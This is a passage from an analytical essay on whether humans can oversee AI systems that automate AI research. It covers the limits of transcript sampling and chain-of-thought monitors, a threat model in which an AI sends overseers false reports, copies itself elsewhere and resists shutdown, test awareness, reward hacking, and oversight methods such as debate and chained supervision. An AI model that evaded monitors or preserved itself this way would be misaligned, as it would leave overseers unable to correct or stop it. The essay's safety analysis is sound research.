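A company that tested each of 10,000 agents separately would have examined none of those 50 million pairs. But most pairs need not interact. If 1,000 agents work in 100 teams of ten, and only the team leaders communicate with other teams, there are 4,500 pairs within teams and 4,950 between leaders. The total of 9,450 is about 2 per cent of the 499,500 pairs possible among 1,000 agents. Ashby observed that living systems are often built like this, with parts linked closely within groups and loosely between them. Such a design works only if the barriers between groups hold, and they did not hold in the Hugging Face break-in.

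Other researchers replied that some organisations run dangerous and complicated technology with very few accidents. From the 1980s a group at Berkeley, including Todd La Porte, Karlene Roberts and Gene Rochlin, studied what they called high-reliability organisations, such as air traffic control and the US Navy's aircraft carriers. On a carrier, a young crew with high turnover launches and lands jets on a moving deck crowded with fuel and weapons. The researchers found that several people watch each operation and that even the most junior can halt a landing. Decisions pass to whoever knows most about the problem, whatever their rank, and people can report their own mistakes without fear of punishment, so crews learn from them. These organisations combined strict procedures with freedom for crews to make decisions on the spot, which Perrow had thought very difficult.

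The political scientist Scott Sagan tested both theories on the US nuclear arsenal in *The Limits of Safety* (1993), and his evidence mostly supported Perrow. During the Cuban missile crisis in 1962, a guard at a base in Duluth, Minnesota, shot at a figure climbing the fence, apparently a bear, and set off the sabotage alarm at nearby airfields. At one in Wisconsin, faulty wiring set off the wrong alarm, and pilots in nuclear-armed fighters prepared to take off to meet a supposed Soviet attack. An officer stopped them by driving onto the runway. The safety system had caused the danger, though there was still enough slack for one person to intervene.

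The two theories can both be true, because an organisation can make accidents rare without making them impossible. Reliable organisations are good evidence that systems do not quickly become uncontrollable as they grow more complex, but AI companies lack some of the conditions that made those organisations reliable. Carrier crews repeat much the same operation thousands of times with equipment that changes slowly, while AI companies introduce new models every few months. The Navy can also put safety ahead of speed on most days, whereas a company in a race may not be able to. Reliability also depends on learning from mistakes, which is possible only if the organisation survives them.

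### More than anyone can read

Artificial researchers would also write more than people could read. Simon Lermen (2026), an AI safety researcher, estimates the gap in *Automating AI Research Poses Novel Risks*. He assumes 10,000 agents that each produce 1,000 tokens a second, or about a trillion tokens a day in total. A thousand people who each read 250 words a minute for 40 hours a week would read about 600 million words a week, or just under 100 million a day. If a token is roughly a word, they could read about one word in every 10,000.

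The assumed speed, taken from a demonstration of one model on Nvidia's Blackwell chips, is high. The agents behind Chan and colleagues' estimate produced roughly 17 tokens a second. At that rate, 10,000 agents running day and night would still write about 175 times as much as the thousand people could read, so the readers would miss more than 99 per cent of it.

Lermen expects the gap to widen. The world's AI computing power has been doubling every seven months. If the number of agents grows at the same rate, their output will rise more than a hundredfold in four years, and a thousand people will then be able to read only about one word in a million. Overseers will therefore need other AI systems to summarise the work.

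Human managers already depend on summaries. The head of a laboratory with thousands of staff doesn't read their notebooks. This works partly because many of the staff understand the work and would object to anything alarming. If copies of one AI model did the work instead, they might all overlook the same problem, and another copy summarizing the work might leave it out as well.

People can also read a random sample of transcripts, such as one in every 10,000. If an agent does something forbidden in 10,000 transcripts, they have a 63 per cent chance of seeing at least one example. If it does so only once, the chance is 0.01 per cent. Sampling is therefore useful for finding repeated misbehaviour, but it can easily miss a single disastrous act. To guard against such an act, overseers need to limit what any agent can do before a person approves it.

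But approval can become a formality. Lermen cites research on other kinds of automation that found people check less carefully after a system has worked well for some time. False alarms have a similar effect. In the recorded talk *Where does the race to automate AI research end?*, Lermen suggests that someone who has seen five false alarms will probably just press "OK" at the sixth. Even a true alarm doesn't show people how to fix the problem.

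Automated monitors often read a model's chain of thought, the reasoning it writes out before it answers. Lermen warns that this text does not always reflect how the model reached its answer, and that some researchers are building models that reason in internal numbers instead of words. An automated researcher told to improve efficiency might adopt such a design if it saved 20 per cent of the computing power, and the monitors would then stop working even if nobody intended harm.

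Lermen's argument depends most on whether people can get an AI overseer they trust. Lermen thinks AI will speed up research on capabilities much more than research on alignment, because a program can check whether code works but not whether a model is honest. Audience members at the talk raised two objections. Far fewer people work on alignment, so extra artificial researchers might make more difference there, and some alignment problems may be mathematical ones that a more capable AI could solve. Lermen considered a large benefit to alignment possible but not very likely, partly because companies would probably give most of their computing power to capabilities. That forecast about companies is plausible, but it isn't a limit on what oversight can achieve. Proposals to have AI systems debate each other or supervise one another in layers are attempts to build the trusted overseer that Lermen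 doubts will arrive in time.

### Speed and understanding

Anthony Aguirre is a physicist who co-founded the Future of Life Institute, which campaigns on the risks of advanced AI. In *Control Inversion* (2025), he argues that people meaningfully control a system only if they can understand it, change its goals, set bounds on its behaviour, overrule its decisions and shut it down. He expects superintelligent systems to absorb their builders' power rather than add to it.

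Aguirre compares an overseer to a chief executive who lives far more slowly than the rest of the company. If the staff work 50 times as fast as the chief executive, they do ten weeks' work during the chief executive's eight-hour day. By the time an instruction arrives, they may have finished the project it refers to. The chief executive can still set long-term goals and forbid certain actions in advance, but can't direct the work as it happens. Making the staff wait for approval would restore control, but the company would lose most of the speed, which its competitors might not be willing to give up.

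Roman Yampolskiy, a computer scientist at the University of Louisville, goes further and argues that full control is impossible in principle. In *On Controllability of AI* (2020), he distinguishes four kinds of control by what a self-driving car might do when a passenger asks it to stop:

- Under explicit control, the car stops at once, even in the middle of a motorway.
- Under implicit control, it uses some common sense and stops on the hard shoulder.
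- Under aligned control, it works out that the passenger probably needs a toilet and drives to the next rest stop.
- Under delegated control, it doesn't wait for a request, and stops at a gym because it thinks the passenger needs exercise.

As the machine's judgement improves, the later options become safer, but the passenger decides less. Yampolskiy concludes that people cannot have both complete safety and complete control. The example shows a trade-off, but a passenger can combine the options. A car could decide where to stop and still obey an emergency button.

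Yampolskiy also argues that explicit control contradicts itself. A machine ordered to disobey cannot comply, because obeying the order would mean disobeying it. This proves that no machine can follow every possible order, but hardly anyone needs one that can. Like the theorem about harmful programs, the argument rules out only a method that works in every case, and it leaves most practical questions open. Yampolskiy himself draws very cautious conclusions. Alfonseca and colleagues quote his earlier view that "an AI should never be let out of the confinement 'box'", which is stricter than the position of Vinge, who thought the box would not hold.

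### Complexity with and without conflict

Accidents like Perrow's and unread transcripts like Lermen's can defeat human control even if every part of the system is working toward its operators' goals. Nobody at Three Mile Island wanted the reactor to melt. But when a complex system has no aim of its own, people can usually investigate its failures. The same fault tends to recur in tests, nothing hides it, and the system does not resist repair. Complexity alone therefore tends to weaken control gradually, and becomes disastrous mainly when a single failure is both fast and irreversible.

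Gaps in control matter more when a system's goals conflict with those of its overseers. Suppose overseers have a good response to 990 of 1,000 possible disturbances. Control fails 1 per cent of the time if disturbances arrive at random, but it can fail every time if an intelligent opponent chooses them and knows which ten are uncovered. Covering another five would halve the failures in the random case but make no difference against the opponent. Ashby noted that his table is the same as the table of pay-offs in game theory, where the other side chooses its moves deliberately.

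A system whose goals conflict with those of its overseers is easier to manage when it is simple. A chess program tries to defeat its opponent, but it can only move pieces on a board, so it poses no danger to its owner. An AI that can write software, send messages and spend money has far more ways to act, and its overseers are much less likely to have guarded against all of them. If its goals conflict with theirs, it is likely to find and use the ones they missed.

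Lermen's worst case requires both an AI with a drive to preserve itself and researchers who can see only summaries. The AI feeds the researchers false reports, then obtains money, rents computers elsewhere and copies itself onto them, so that people can no longer return to an earlier model, retrain it or switch it off. Lermen points out that AI systems have already done some of these things separately, such as copying themselves in controlled tests. Doing all of them undetected would be much harder. If the AI had no wish to resist, people could still overlook a serious fault in it, but they could switch it off once they noticed the fault.

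Aguirre argues that even a perfectly aligned superintelligence would leave people with only nominal control, because they could not understand the decisions they were approving. A patient who knows nothing about surgery is in a similar position. The patient can refuse an operation, ask for a second opinion or change surgeons. These options give the patient real control, but only if the advice is honest and the alternatives are workable. A government that relied on AI for its economy and defence might have the legal right to switch the systems off but be unable to do so without ruin.

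Overseers may also be unable to tell whether a conflict exists, and ruling one out by inspection becomes harder as a model's internal workings grow more complex. Lermen cites Anthropic's tests of Claude Mythos Preview, in which the model mentioned that it might be in a test in about 1 per cent of transcripts. Researchers who examined its internal activity found signs of that awareness in 29 per cent. Such awareness makes good behaviour in the test weaker evidence of good behaviour elsewhere, though it does not show that the model wants to deceive its testers.

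## The case that oversight can grow with capability

Lermen doubts that people will have an AI overseer they can trust by the time they need one. Researchers on scalable oversight, who study how weaker overseers can supervise stronger systems, often with AI help, are more hopeful. A more capable AI is harder to check, but it is also better at helping overseers check. If that help improves as fast as checking gets harder, people can keep supervising systems more capable than themselves.

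Automation itself can make some oversight easier. Chan, Padarath and colleagues (2026) point out in *Measuring AI R&D Automation* that AI systems leave logs and written reasoning, which can make their work easier to audit than a person's. Companies can also monitor AI systems continuously, which human employees would not accept, and AI that takes over routine coding gives researchers more time to review results. But the same automation could produce results that rest on mathematics no reviewer knows. The extra logs and review time help only if overseers have a method for using them to judge the work correctly.

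### Checking a proof

The simplest method relies on tasks whose results are easier to check than to produce. Fermat's Last Theorem states that no positive whole numbers satisfy aⁿ + bⁿ = cⁿ when n is greater than 2. Mathematicians needed more than 350 years to find a proof, and few people can follow it. But if someone writes such a proof in the language of Lean, a program that checks mathematical arguments, Lean goes through it one step at a time and accepts a step only if it follows from earlier ones by fixed logical rules. The part of Lean that does this is small, needs no mathematical insight, and works the same way whether a student or a superintelligence wrote the proof.

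People still have to read the theorem's statement and definitions, because Lean would accept a valid proof of the wrong theorem. That is usually far less work than reading the proof. This kind of oversight grows with capability almost automatically, since a stronger AI can prove harder theorems and the same checker can check them with more computer time.

The method works only where there is a clear check. No program can check whether an economic plan is wise, and producing a plausible plan may well be easier than judging it. Software can be partly checked. Tests quickly show whether a program gives the right output in the cases someone thought to try, but a reviewer may need a week to find a flaw that took a minute to write.

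### Two debaters and a judge

*AI safety via debate* (Irving, Christiano and Amodei, 2018) proposed a way for people to check answers that they can't check unaided. Two AI systems take turns making short statements, and a human judge decides which gave the most true and useful information. Training rewards each system only for winning. The proposal depends on the claim that in this game "it is harder to lie than to refute a lie". If that is right, both systems do best by telling the truth as convincingly as they can.

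Irving and colleagues illustrate this with prime numbers. Suppose one system, Alice, says there are 78,499 primes up to a million. The true figure is 78,498, but the judge has no time to test a million numbers. Alice must also say how many primes lie in each half of the range, and the two figures must add up to her total. At least one of them must be wrong, and her opponent, Bob, says which. They repeat this with the half Bob picks, and after 20 divisions they disagree about a single number, which the judge tests for primality. For a range of a trillion, 40 divisions are enough.

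Complexity theory, which sorts problems by the resources needed to solve them, gives a more general result. Suppose the judge can do only calculations whose length grows moderately with the length of the question, for example with its square or cube. This judge alone can answer the questions in a class called P. If one system supplies evidence, such as a proof, the judge can settle the questions in the class NP. If two systems debate perfectly for enough turns, the judge can settle every question in PSPACE, the class of problems a computer could solve with a moderate amount of memory, though perhaps only after an astronomically long time. Mathematicians strongly suspect, but have not proved, that PSPACE is much larger than NP.

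Irving and colleagues also ran a small experiment in which the judge was a program that identified handwritten digits from six pixels. With random pixels, it was right 59.4 per cent of the time. When an honest debater and a liar took turns choosing the pixels, the honest one won 88.9 per cent of the time. But neither debater could lie about the pixels themselves, and few real arguments rest on facts that certain.

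### Making the theory more realistic

The original theory assumed that the honest debater could do an exponential amount of computation. *Scalable AI Safety via Doubly-Efficient Debate* (Brown-Cohen, Irving and Piliouras, 2023) removed this assumption, so that the honest debater needs only a moderate amount, even against a much more powerful dishonest one. But the debaters must write out their whole argument in a form that people can judge. Going into detail only on the disputed parts would take less work, but it allows obfuscation, in which a dishonest debater divides an easy question into claims so difficult that the honest one knows something is wrong but cannot find the error.

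*Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate* (Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues, 2025) describes a debate in which Alice, the prover, divides the question into smaller claims and Bob, the estimator, gives the probability that each is true. Alice must then say which estimate is wrong and whether it is too high or too low. If her argument contains a flaw that neither can find, Bob can give her claims low probabilities, and she cannot show that any of those estimates is unreasonable.

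Some correct arguments fail under these rules too. Suppose an argument needs 100 independent claims to be true. If each is 99.9 per cent certain, the argument is 90 per cent likely to hold, but if each is 99 per cent certain, the figure falls to 37 per cent. The method rejects arguments that are this sensitive to small changes in certainty, which makes it safer but less useful. The main theorem in an earlier version of the paper was wrong because it defined this sensitivity badly. Three of the paper's authors later found and fixed the error.

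*Debate is efficient with your time* (Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues, 2026) is about how much the judge has to read. Alice writes out every step of a calculation, Bob points to one that he says is wrong, and the judge checks only that step. If the calculation has about a billion simple steps, Bob needs 30 bits (yes-or-no digits) to identify one of them. The judge reads those 30 bits and three more to check the step, for a total of 33.

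This partly answers Lermen's worry that automated researchers would write far more than people could read. An opponent with a reason to find a disastrous act could search everything and show people the line that contains it, so they would not have to rely on random samples. The result assumes that the opponent always finds the error and that the work consists of small steps with definite rules.

### Debate with real judges

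Experiments have found smaller benefits than the theory allows. In *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not* (Carro, Mester and colleagues, 2026), people chose between two statements about little-known scientific developments before and after reading a debate between two copies of Claude Opus 4.5. Their accuracy rose from 41.3 to 57.6 per cent, while hearing from a single AI adviser brought no improvement. However, random guessing would have scored 50 per cent, so much of the gain came from correcting false beliefs. *AI Debate Aids Assessment of Controversial Claims* (2025) also found that debate made people more accurate than a single adviser did, in its case about COVID-19.

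Human judges also respond to things other than the evidence. In *AI Safety via Debate is Compromised by Cognitive Biases*, Liu, Rashkovan and colleagues (2026) asked 369 people to judge debates about detective stories. Changing only how one side presented its case moved verdicts towards that side by 8.6 percentage points. The researchers had selected presentations that swayed at least one AI judge, so the effect in ordinary debates may be smaller. The effect could help the honest side as easily as the dishonest one, but it weakens the link between winning and being right, which debate depends on.

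When the judge is a weaker AI, whether debate helps depends on the critic. *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* (Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal, 2026) tested five pairs of models on programming problems and visual puzzles. Debate helped in three pairs, mainly by stopping the judge from accepting wrong answers. In those pairs, the critic was better than the judge at recognising a correct answer, and the judge tested the critic's claims instead of just summarising them. Nearly all the benefit came from the critic's first assessment, and later rebuttals made no measurable difference. The method therefore needs less computation, but the experiment gives little support for the long exchanges described in the theory.

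Debate may be more useful during training than afterwards. When a model learns from an AI judge's scores, it can learn to get high scores without doing the task well, a problem called reward hacking. Kenton, Janzer and colleagues (2026), in *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF*, trained a Google model on mathematics with a weaker model as judge. Without a critic, the model's scores kept rising while its accuracy fell. With a critic rewarded for convincing the judge that solutions were wrong, the judge stayed reliable for much longer.

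| Source of the training reward | Highest accuracy on new problems |
|---|---|
| Weaker AI judge alone | 72.6% |
| Weaker AI judge with a critic | 74.7% |
| Correct answers | 77.3% |

The critic closed about 45 per cent of the gap between the judge alone and training on correct answers. It also kept accuracy near its peak as training continued, which matters more because nobody without an answer key would know when to stop. Kenton and colleagues also found that a second round of argument helped when they made the judge weaker, which is closer to what the theory predicts.

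The researchers had to limit the critic to 150 words. In early runs without a limit, it won almost every debate by exploiting the judge's weaknesses, and they think debate training would produce this result by default. But the limit can keep a critic from explaining a subtle mistake. It is not yet known whether the method works outside mathematics, where there may be no correct answer to compare with.

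### Passing oversight up a chain

If a judge can supervise a somewhat stronger system, that system might, once it passes inspection, supervise a still stronger one, and so on. *Human-LLM Deliberation as Interactive Proof* (2026) describes two related methods. Iterated amplification trains a system on hard questions by combining answers to easier ones, and weak-to-strong supervision trains a strong model on a weaker model's answers.

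Engels, Baek and colleagues (2025), in *Scaling Laws For Scalable Oversight*, tried to measure how well this would work. They had AI models play games in which one side, the Guard, tries to oversee the other, the Houdini. From the results, each model received two ratings for each game, one for each role. As in chess, the difference in ratings gives the chance of winning:

Guard's chance = 1 / (1 + 10^((H − G)/400))

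G and H are the two players' ratings. Equal ratings give each side an even chance, and a Guard with a 400-point lead wins about 91 per cent of the time.

Engels and colleagues then compared these ratings with a separate measure of general ability, based on people's votes for the better of two models' answers. They assume that skill at a game rises in a straight line with general ability between two flat stretches, a lower one where a model is too weak to play at all and an upper one where extra ability no longer helps, as in noughts and crosses.

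They then estimated the chance that a chain starting from a trusted model could oversee one with a general rating 400 points higher:

| Game | The overseer's task | Chance of success |
|---|---|---|
| Debate | decide which of two debaters is right | 51.7% |
| Mafia | identify a hidden enemy through group discussion | 13.5% |
| Backdoor Code | find hidden harmful behaviour in a program | 10.0% |
| Wargames | keep an AI contained in a role-played scenario | 9.4% |

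A judge in Debate who guessed would be right half the time, so its much better figure overstates its advantage over the others. All four figures already use the best number of steps, and success generally becomes less likely as the gap grows. For comparison, Engels and colleagues cite a US standard for nuclear reactors that requires the chance of core damage to be below one in 10,000 a year.

More steps make each gap smaller but add chances to fail, because every step must succeed. Suppose the final system is 800 points stronger than the first overseer, and each point of general ability adds one point to either side's rating in the game. The table compares two games between an equally able Guard and Houdini. In one, the Guard has an 800-point advantage, and in the other, neither side has an advantage.

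| Steps | Each step succeeds (Guard favoured) | Whole chain succeeds (Guard favoured) | Whole chain succeeds (no advantage) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 50% | 50% | 1% |
| 2 | 90.9% | 83% | 0.8% |
| 5 | 97.5% | 88% | 0.2% |
| 20 | 98.8% | 78% | almost never |

Engels and colleagues do this calculation for every number of steps from one to twenty and choose the best. In the example, five steps are best when the game favours the Guard. When it doesn't, a single step is best, though it almost always fails. Chains can therefore extend only an advantage the overseer already has, so they work only for tasks in which checking is easier than escaping the check.

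In every game except Backdoor Code, the overseers' ratings rose more with general ability than their opponents' ratings did. This is somewhat encouraging, because if that pattern continued across all four games, stronger models would be easier for equally capable models to supervise. However, the games are simple, and the models acted as opponents only because they were instructed to.

The risk of failure also accumulates when a company repeats the whole process. If a chain succeeds 90 per cent of the time and one failure means permanent loss of control, the chance of still being in control falls below half after seven repetitions. With 99 per cent success, that takes 69 repetitions. An intelligence explosion would compress those repetitions into less time, so overseers would need a much lower failure rate per repetition to stay in control for the same number of years.

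### Overseers that make the same mistakes

The obvious way to lower the failure rate is to use several overseers. If each is right 80 per cent of the time and they make their mistakes independently, a majority vote of three is right about 90 per cent of the time, and a majority vote of seven about 97 per cent. But if all seven make the same mistakes, the majority is right only 80 per cent of the time.

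Carro and colleagues found evidence of both patterns. Weighted voting raised the accuracy of groups of people from 45.8 to 65.3 per cent, but no way of combining AI judges significantly improved their accuracy, even with more judges. When copies of the same model discussed a case, a minority with the right answer gave it up more often than a minority with the wrong answer corrected it. The opposite happened when the judges were different models.

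Using different models may therefore help, but developers often train them on similar data with similar methods. The problem is worse in a chain, where an overseer may have helped train the system it inspects and passed on its own blind spots. Engels and colleagues multiply the success rates of the steps as if they were independent. Shared mistakes could make the true success rate higher or lower than this estimate, and would make a failure harder to notice because all the inspectors would miss it.

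### Many services instead of one agent

People might need to do less oversight if they built systems that were easier to oversee. Drexler, whose ideas on confinement Vinge had criticised, argued in his 2019 report *Reframing Superintelligence* that advanced AI could take the form of many services, each of which does a limited task with limited resources and then stops. Together, he argued, they could do whatever a single superintelligent agent could do, including developing new services. AI research might then speed up greatly without any one system redesigning itself or pursuing plans of its own.

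In drug development, for example, one service might propose molecules, a second predict which are poisonous and a third design the trials, while people decide which trials to run. The service that predicts poisons doesn't need money, internet access or memory of past work. Overseers can test it on molecules whose effects they already know and compare its answers with a rival service's. In Ashby's terms, narrow tasks reduce the variety that each overseer has to handle.

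The proposal depends on these limits still holding when people connect the services. Suppose a project passes through 12 services that need an hour of computing in total. If a person takes an hour to approve each result, the project takes 13 hours. If the services pass their results straight to one another, it takes one hour. But the whole network may then act much like the agent Drexler wanted to avoid, even though each service still has a narrow task.

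A company will be tempted to remove the approvals if its competitors sell a single agent that does the whole job in an hour. Many companies now sell agents that carry out long tasks with little supervision, so competition alone has not kept the industry to bounded services. Drexler's argument still shows that a very capable AI industry does not have to be built around general agents. Customers and regulators could insist on the limits in the fields where mistakes would be worst.

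### Guarantees of safety

The most demanding proposals would allow a powerful system to operate only if its developers could show in advance that it was safe. *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* (2024) compares such systems to critical infrastructure, which must already meet high safety standards. Above a certain level of risk or capability, the developers would have to provide evidence strong enough to justify high confidence. The approach has three parts:

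- A world model describes mathematically how the system's actions affect its surroundings.
- A safety specification states which effects are acceptable.
- A verifier checks a proof, or some weaker quantitative guarantee, that the system meets the specification if the world model is correct.

For an AI that controls an insulin pump, the world model describes how doses change a patient's blood sugar, and the specification requires that blood sugar never fall below a certain level. The verifier checks a proof that no sequence of doses the pump allows can break this rule. The AI that chooses the doses can be arbitrarily complicated if the proof concerns only a simple program that blocks dangerous doses. Turing's and Rice's theorems do not rule out a proof about one particular program.

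As with Lean, a more capable AI can help by finding longer proofs and building more detailed world models, while the verifier stays simple. But the guarantee is only as good as the other two parts. If the patient takes a medicine that the world model leaves out, the patient may be harmed even though the proof is valid. Doctors know a great deal about insulin, but nobody has a comparably accurate model of how an AI adviser's suggestions would affect an economy, or a mathematical definition of the harms it should avoid. An AI could draft both, but people would have to judge the drafts without a clear way to check them.

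Guarantees would also take time and money. Chan, Padarath and colleagues distinguish an organisation's capacity for oversight from the oversight it achieves, because cost or negligence can keep it from using the tools it has. *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* argues that systems with guarantees could remain competitive with those without them. This is most plausible where customers already pay for reliability, as in aviation or medical devices. Elsewhere, a developer that skipped the proof could release its system sooner, unless the law required a proof from every developer.

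## Is the feedback loop in AI research strong enough?

The time available to build such safeguards depends partly on whether AI research can keep speeding itself up. In September 2026, Cunningham and colleagues tried to estimate this from public data. In their central estimates, the feedback loop has a little over half the strength it would need to do so. But these estimates are so uncertain that a plausible change to one input can move the loop past the threshold.

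### Three numbers multiplied together

Better algorithms make AI models more capable, more capable models add to research effort, and more research effort finds better algorithms. Progress becomes self-sustaining, with no growth in staff or chips, if the strengths of these links multiply to more than one:

return to research × response of research effort to capability × response of capability to efficiency > 1

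Cunningham and colleagues estimate the return to research, called r in earlier sections, by comparing the growth of algorithmic efficiency with the growth of research effort. They take efficiency to have tripled each year. They assume that research effort also tripled, because staff at the leading companies had been growing two- to threefold a year and the world's stock of AI chips 3.3-fold. On these figures, efficiency has grown about as fast as effort, so r is about 1.

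They measure capability with the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines the results of many tests into one score. Across past models, doubling the training compute has added about 4.5 points. They assume that doubling algorithmic efficiency does the same. In the formula, this response is 6.5, the number of points gained when efficiency rises by a factor of e (about 2.7).

Nobody has measured how much research effort rises with capability, so the group calculate how large the rise would have to be for the feedback loop to be strong enough. With the other terms at 1 and 6.5, the threshold is 1/6.5, or about 0.15, which means each extra point on the index must bring roughly 15 per cent more research effort. Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.8 scores one point more than Opus 4.7, so moving from 4.7 to 4.8 would have to make the company's research about 15 per cent more productive.

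The group then compare this with what Anthropic's staff have reported. Opus 4.8 scores 16 points more than Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which came out in February 2025. At that time, studies had not clearly shown that AI sped up engineers at all. Staff surveyed about a later model, Claude Mythos Preview, said it made them about four times as productive. A fourfold gain spread evenly over 16 points is a compounding gain of about 9 per cent a point (ln 4 / 16 ≈ 0.087). The product of the three terms is then 1 × 0.087 × 6.5, or about 0.56.

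At these values, doubling efficiency adds 4.5 points of capability, which increases research effort by about 48 per cent. But with a return of 1, each doubling takes twice as much research as the last. Even if the extra work can be divided among researchers without loss, the next doubling therefore takes about a third longer. For doublings to continue at the same pace, the 16-point gain would have had to make researchers nearly twelve times as productive.

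### How easily the answer changes

The table recalculates the product after changing one input at a time, using other estimates that Cunningham and colleagues cite.

| Change | Product |
|---|---|
| None | 0.56 |
| Efficiency grows tenfold a year (highest estimate for the whole development process) | 1.18 |
| Efficiency grows 2.5-fold a year (main training run only, largest models) | 0.47 |
| Efficiency grows 1.5-fold a year (main training run only, small models) | 0.21 |
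| AI makes researchers twice as productive, not four times | 0.28 |
| AI makes people four times as productive, but their work is only a third of research effort | 0.19 |

Only the tenfold estimate crosses the threshold. It includes improvements that the threefold figure leaves out, such as those made after the main training run, so it may well be the more relevant figure. But the research effort behind those improvements may have grown more than threefold. The group leave out the hundredfold rise in the share of OpenAI's research compute that went to internal coding models, because they think this compute was a small part of research spending. If it made up 5 per cent of spending and kept growing at the same pace, the return to research would fall by about a quarter, and the product in the tenfold case would drop from 1.18 to 0.86.

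The fourfold speed-up is the weakest figure. It comes from people's guesses about their own productivity, and the group think it is very likely too high. In a wider METR survey, technical workers reported gains of 1.4 to 2 times. Research as a whole should also speed up less than the people doing it, because experiments also need chips.

Averaging over 16 points could make the loop look weaker than it now is. If the first eight points raised productivity by only 15 per cent and the next eight supplied the rest of the fourfold gain, each of the later points would have been worth almost 16 per cent, just over the threshold. Cunningham and colleagues expect this kind of pattern because the move from GPT-4 to GPT-5 helped researchers much more than the move from GPT-1 to GPT-2. The speed-up and the score also come from two different models, so the fourfold gain may not correspond to 16 points.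 If it took only nine, the gain per point would reach the threshold.

The calculation also leaves out economic feedback loops, in which revenue from better models pays for more chips. In the group's fuller model, the strengths of the economic and research loops add together, so the economic loops would have to supply the missing 0.44. They could do so if each point of capability raised the money for training chips by about 7 per cent. AI companies' revenue has grown around threefold a year, but investors finance most of their spending. Nobody has separated the effect of better models from that of other things that attract money.

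The result of 0.56 is therefore weak evidence that the loop was below the threshold on average between early 2025 and mid-2026, and it provides almost no evidence about 2027.

### Can researchers replace experiments?

If AI takes over more of the research, each gain in capability could raise research effort by more than it does now, because a better model would speed up more of the work. It could also raise effort by less, if millions of artificial researchers lack the chips to test their ideas. The outcome depends on how easily research labour can replace compute, which economists call the elasticity of substitution between the two.

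In *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?*, the economists Parker Whitfill and Cheryl Wu estimated this elasticity from how OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic and the Chinese company DeepSeek spent their money. Their data covered 27 company-years between 2014 and 2024. Over that period, computation became much cheaper relative to researchers' wages, and the companies used far more of it per employee. Whitfill and Wu got opposite results depending on how they explained this increase.

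In their first version, companies responded to a 1 per cent rise in the price of labour relative to compute by using about 2.58 per cent more compute per employee. This elasticity of 2.58 means that researchers and compute can easily replace each other.

The second version counts experiments close in size to the company's largest model instead of raw compute. If compute becomes ten times cheaper but the largest model takes 100 times as much of it to train, an experiment at that size costs ten times as much. The company then buys more compute for each researcher to run larger experiments, not to replace people with machines. In this version, the estimated elasticity is −0.10. The model doesn't allow negative values, but the estimate is statistically indistinguishable from zero. An elasticity of zero would mean that extra researchers achieve nothing without more large experiments.

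A software intelligence explosion is possible with an elasticity above one if the gains from extra researchers outweigh the growing difficulty of finding ideas. With an elasticity below one, ideas would have to become so much easier to find that even a fixed human staff would set off an explosion, which Whitfill and Wu consider fairly implausible.

The two estimates are not reliable enough to choose between them. Whitfill and Wu had no record of how much compute each company used for research, so they assumed it was always a third of the compute used for training, based on a press report about OpenAI's spending in 2024. This assumption fixes the number of near-frontier experiments, and they acknowledge that it could make the second estimate badly wrong. Epoch estimates that OpenAI's experiments in 2024 used nine times as much compute as its final training runs. If the assumed ratio were wrong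 by the same factor every year, neither result would be distorted, but if the true ratio changed over time, both could be.

The first estimate is also sensitive to the choice of data and method. It falls to 1.49 with data from 2020 onwards, and to 0.89 when Whitfill and Wu calculate compute prices differently. They describe the results of these checks as qualitatively similar, but 0.89 is below 1, the threshold between complements and substitutes.

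The second version leaves a way around the bottleneck. If a test with a thousandth of the compute predicts how a method will work at full size, a company can run 1,000 times as many tests. That gives research a large one-time boost. To keep avoiding the bottleneck, artificial researchers would have to keep getting better at learning from small experiments, a possibility that Whitfill and Wu did not model.

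### Gains that need larger machines

Algorithms that work best on large machines could also weaken the feedback loop. The figure of 6.5 rests on the assumption that better algorithms can substitute for extra training compute. In *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI*, Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues (2025) tested whether past improvements had done so.

Researchers examined an earlier estimate that language-model training became 22,000 times as efficient between 2012 and 2023. They replaced newer components of a small modern model with older ones and measured how much more compute the altered model needed to reach the same performance. Most of the newer components improved efficiency by less than a factor of two. Multiplying the separate gains gave a factor of 21.7, but some of them evidently overlap, because all the changes together made the model only 7.9 times as efficient as an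 LSTM, the older kind of network that transformers replaced.

The missing gains seemed to depend on scale. Transformers needed about an eighth of the compute of LSTMs to reach a fairly weak level of performance, but only a twenty-ninth to reach a stronger one. Gundlach and colleagues extended this trend to the compute that developers used in 2023, where switching to an early form of transformer would have reduced the compute needed by a factor of 352. Developers had also learned to increase training data in step with network size, which contributed a further factor of 3.7. The other improvements in their calculation contributed 2.6, for a combined factor of about 3,360. The first two changes help more at larger scales, and together they accounted for 88 per cent of the total, measured in doublings.

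If this is right, much of what looks like steady invention came from using a few inventions on ever larger machines. A software intelligence explosion could not keep making gains this way, because its number of chips doesn't grow. Cunningham and colleagues illustrate the problem with an extreme case, in which capability equals training compute multiplied by either efficiency or compute, whichever is smaller. With compute at 100, raising efficiency from 50 to 100 doubles capability from 5,000 to 10,000. Raising efficiency further, to 1,000, adds nothing unless compute also grows.

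Scale also makes the measured rate of progress depend on the baseline algorithm. Suppose developers build ever larger mixture-of-experts transformers, which use only part of the network for each token. Their efficiency appears to grow by 63 per cent a year relative to an LSTM, but not at all relative to an ordinary transformer, over which their advantage stays at a factor of two. Similarly, a comparison with GPT-2 could show rapid progress in algorithms even if a developer starting from this year's methods would gain little.

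The evidence comes from very small models, with at most 29 million parameters, and the factor of 352 is a long extrapolation from them. Gundlach and colleagues acknowledge that better-tuned LSTMs might narrow the gap. *Algorithmic progress in language models* (Anson Ho and colleagues, 2024), the source of the 22,000 figure, fitted statistical models to the historical record and found little sign that gains grow with scale. Experiments are better at isolating the cause, because larger models in the historical record also tended to be newer, but only that record includes models of the relevant size.

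The experiments also stop at methods from 2023. They leave out training models to reason at length, which one estimate treats as equivalent to a tenfold increase in training compute. Cunningham and colleagues also point out that developers may have found methods suited to large machines because they had large machines. AI systems doing research with a fixed stock of chips would have reason to look for methods that make better use of small machines. Nobody knows how many such methods there are, so the experiments weaken the case for a rapid software explosion but don't rule one out.

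### Acceleration that is narrow or brief

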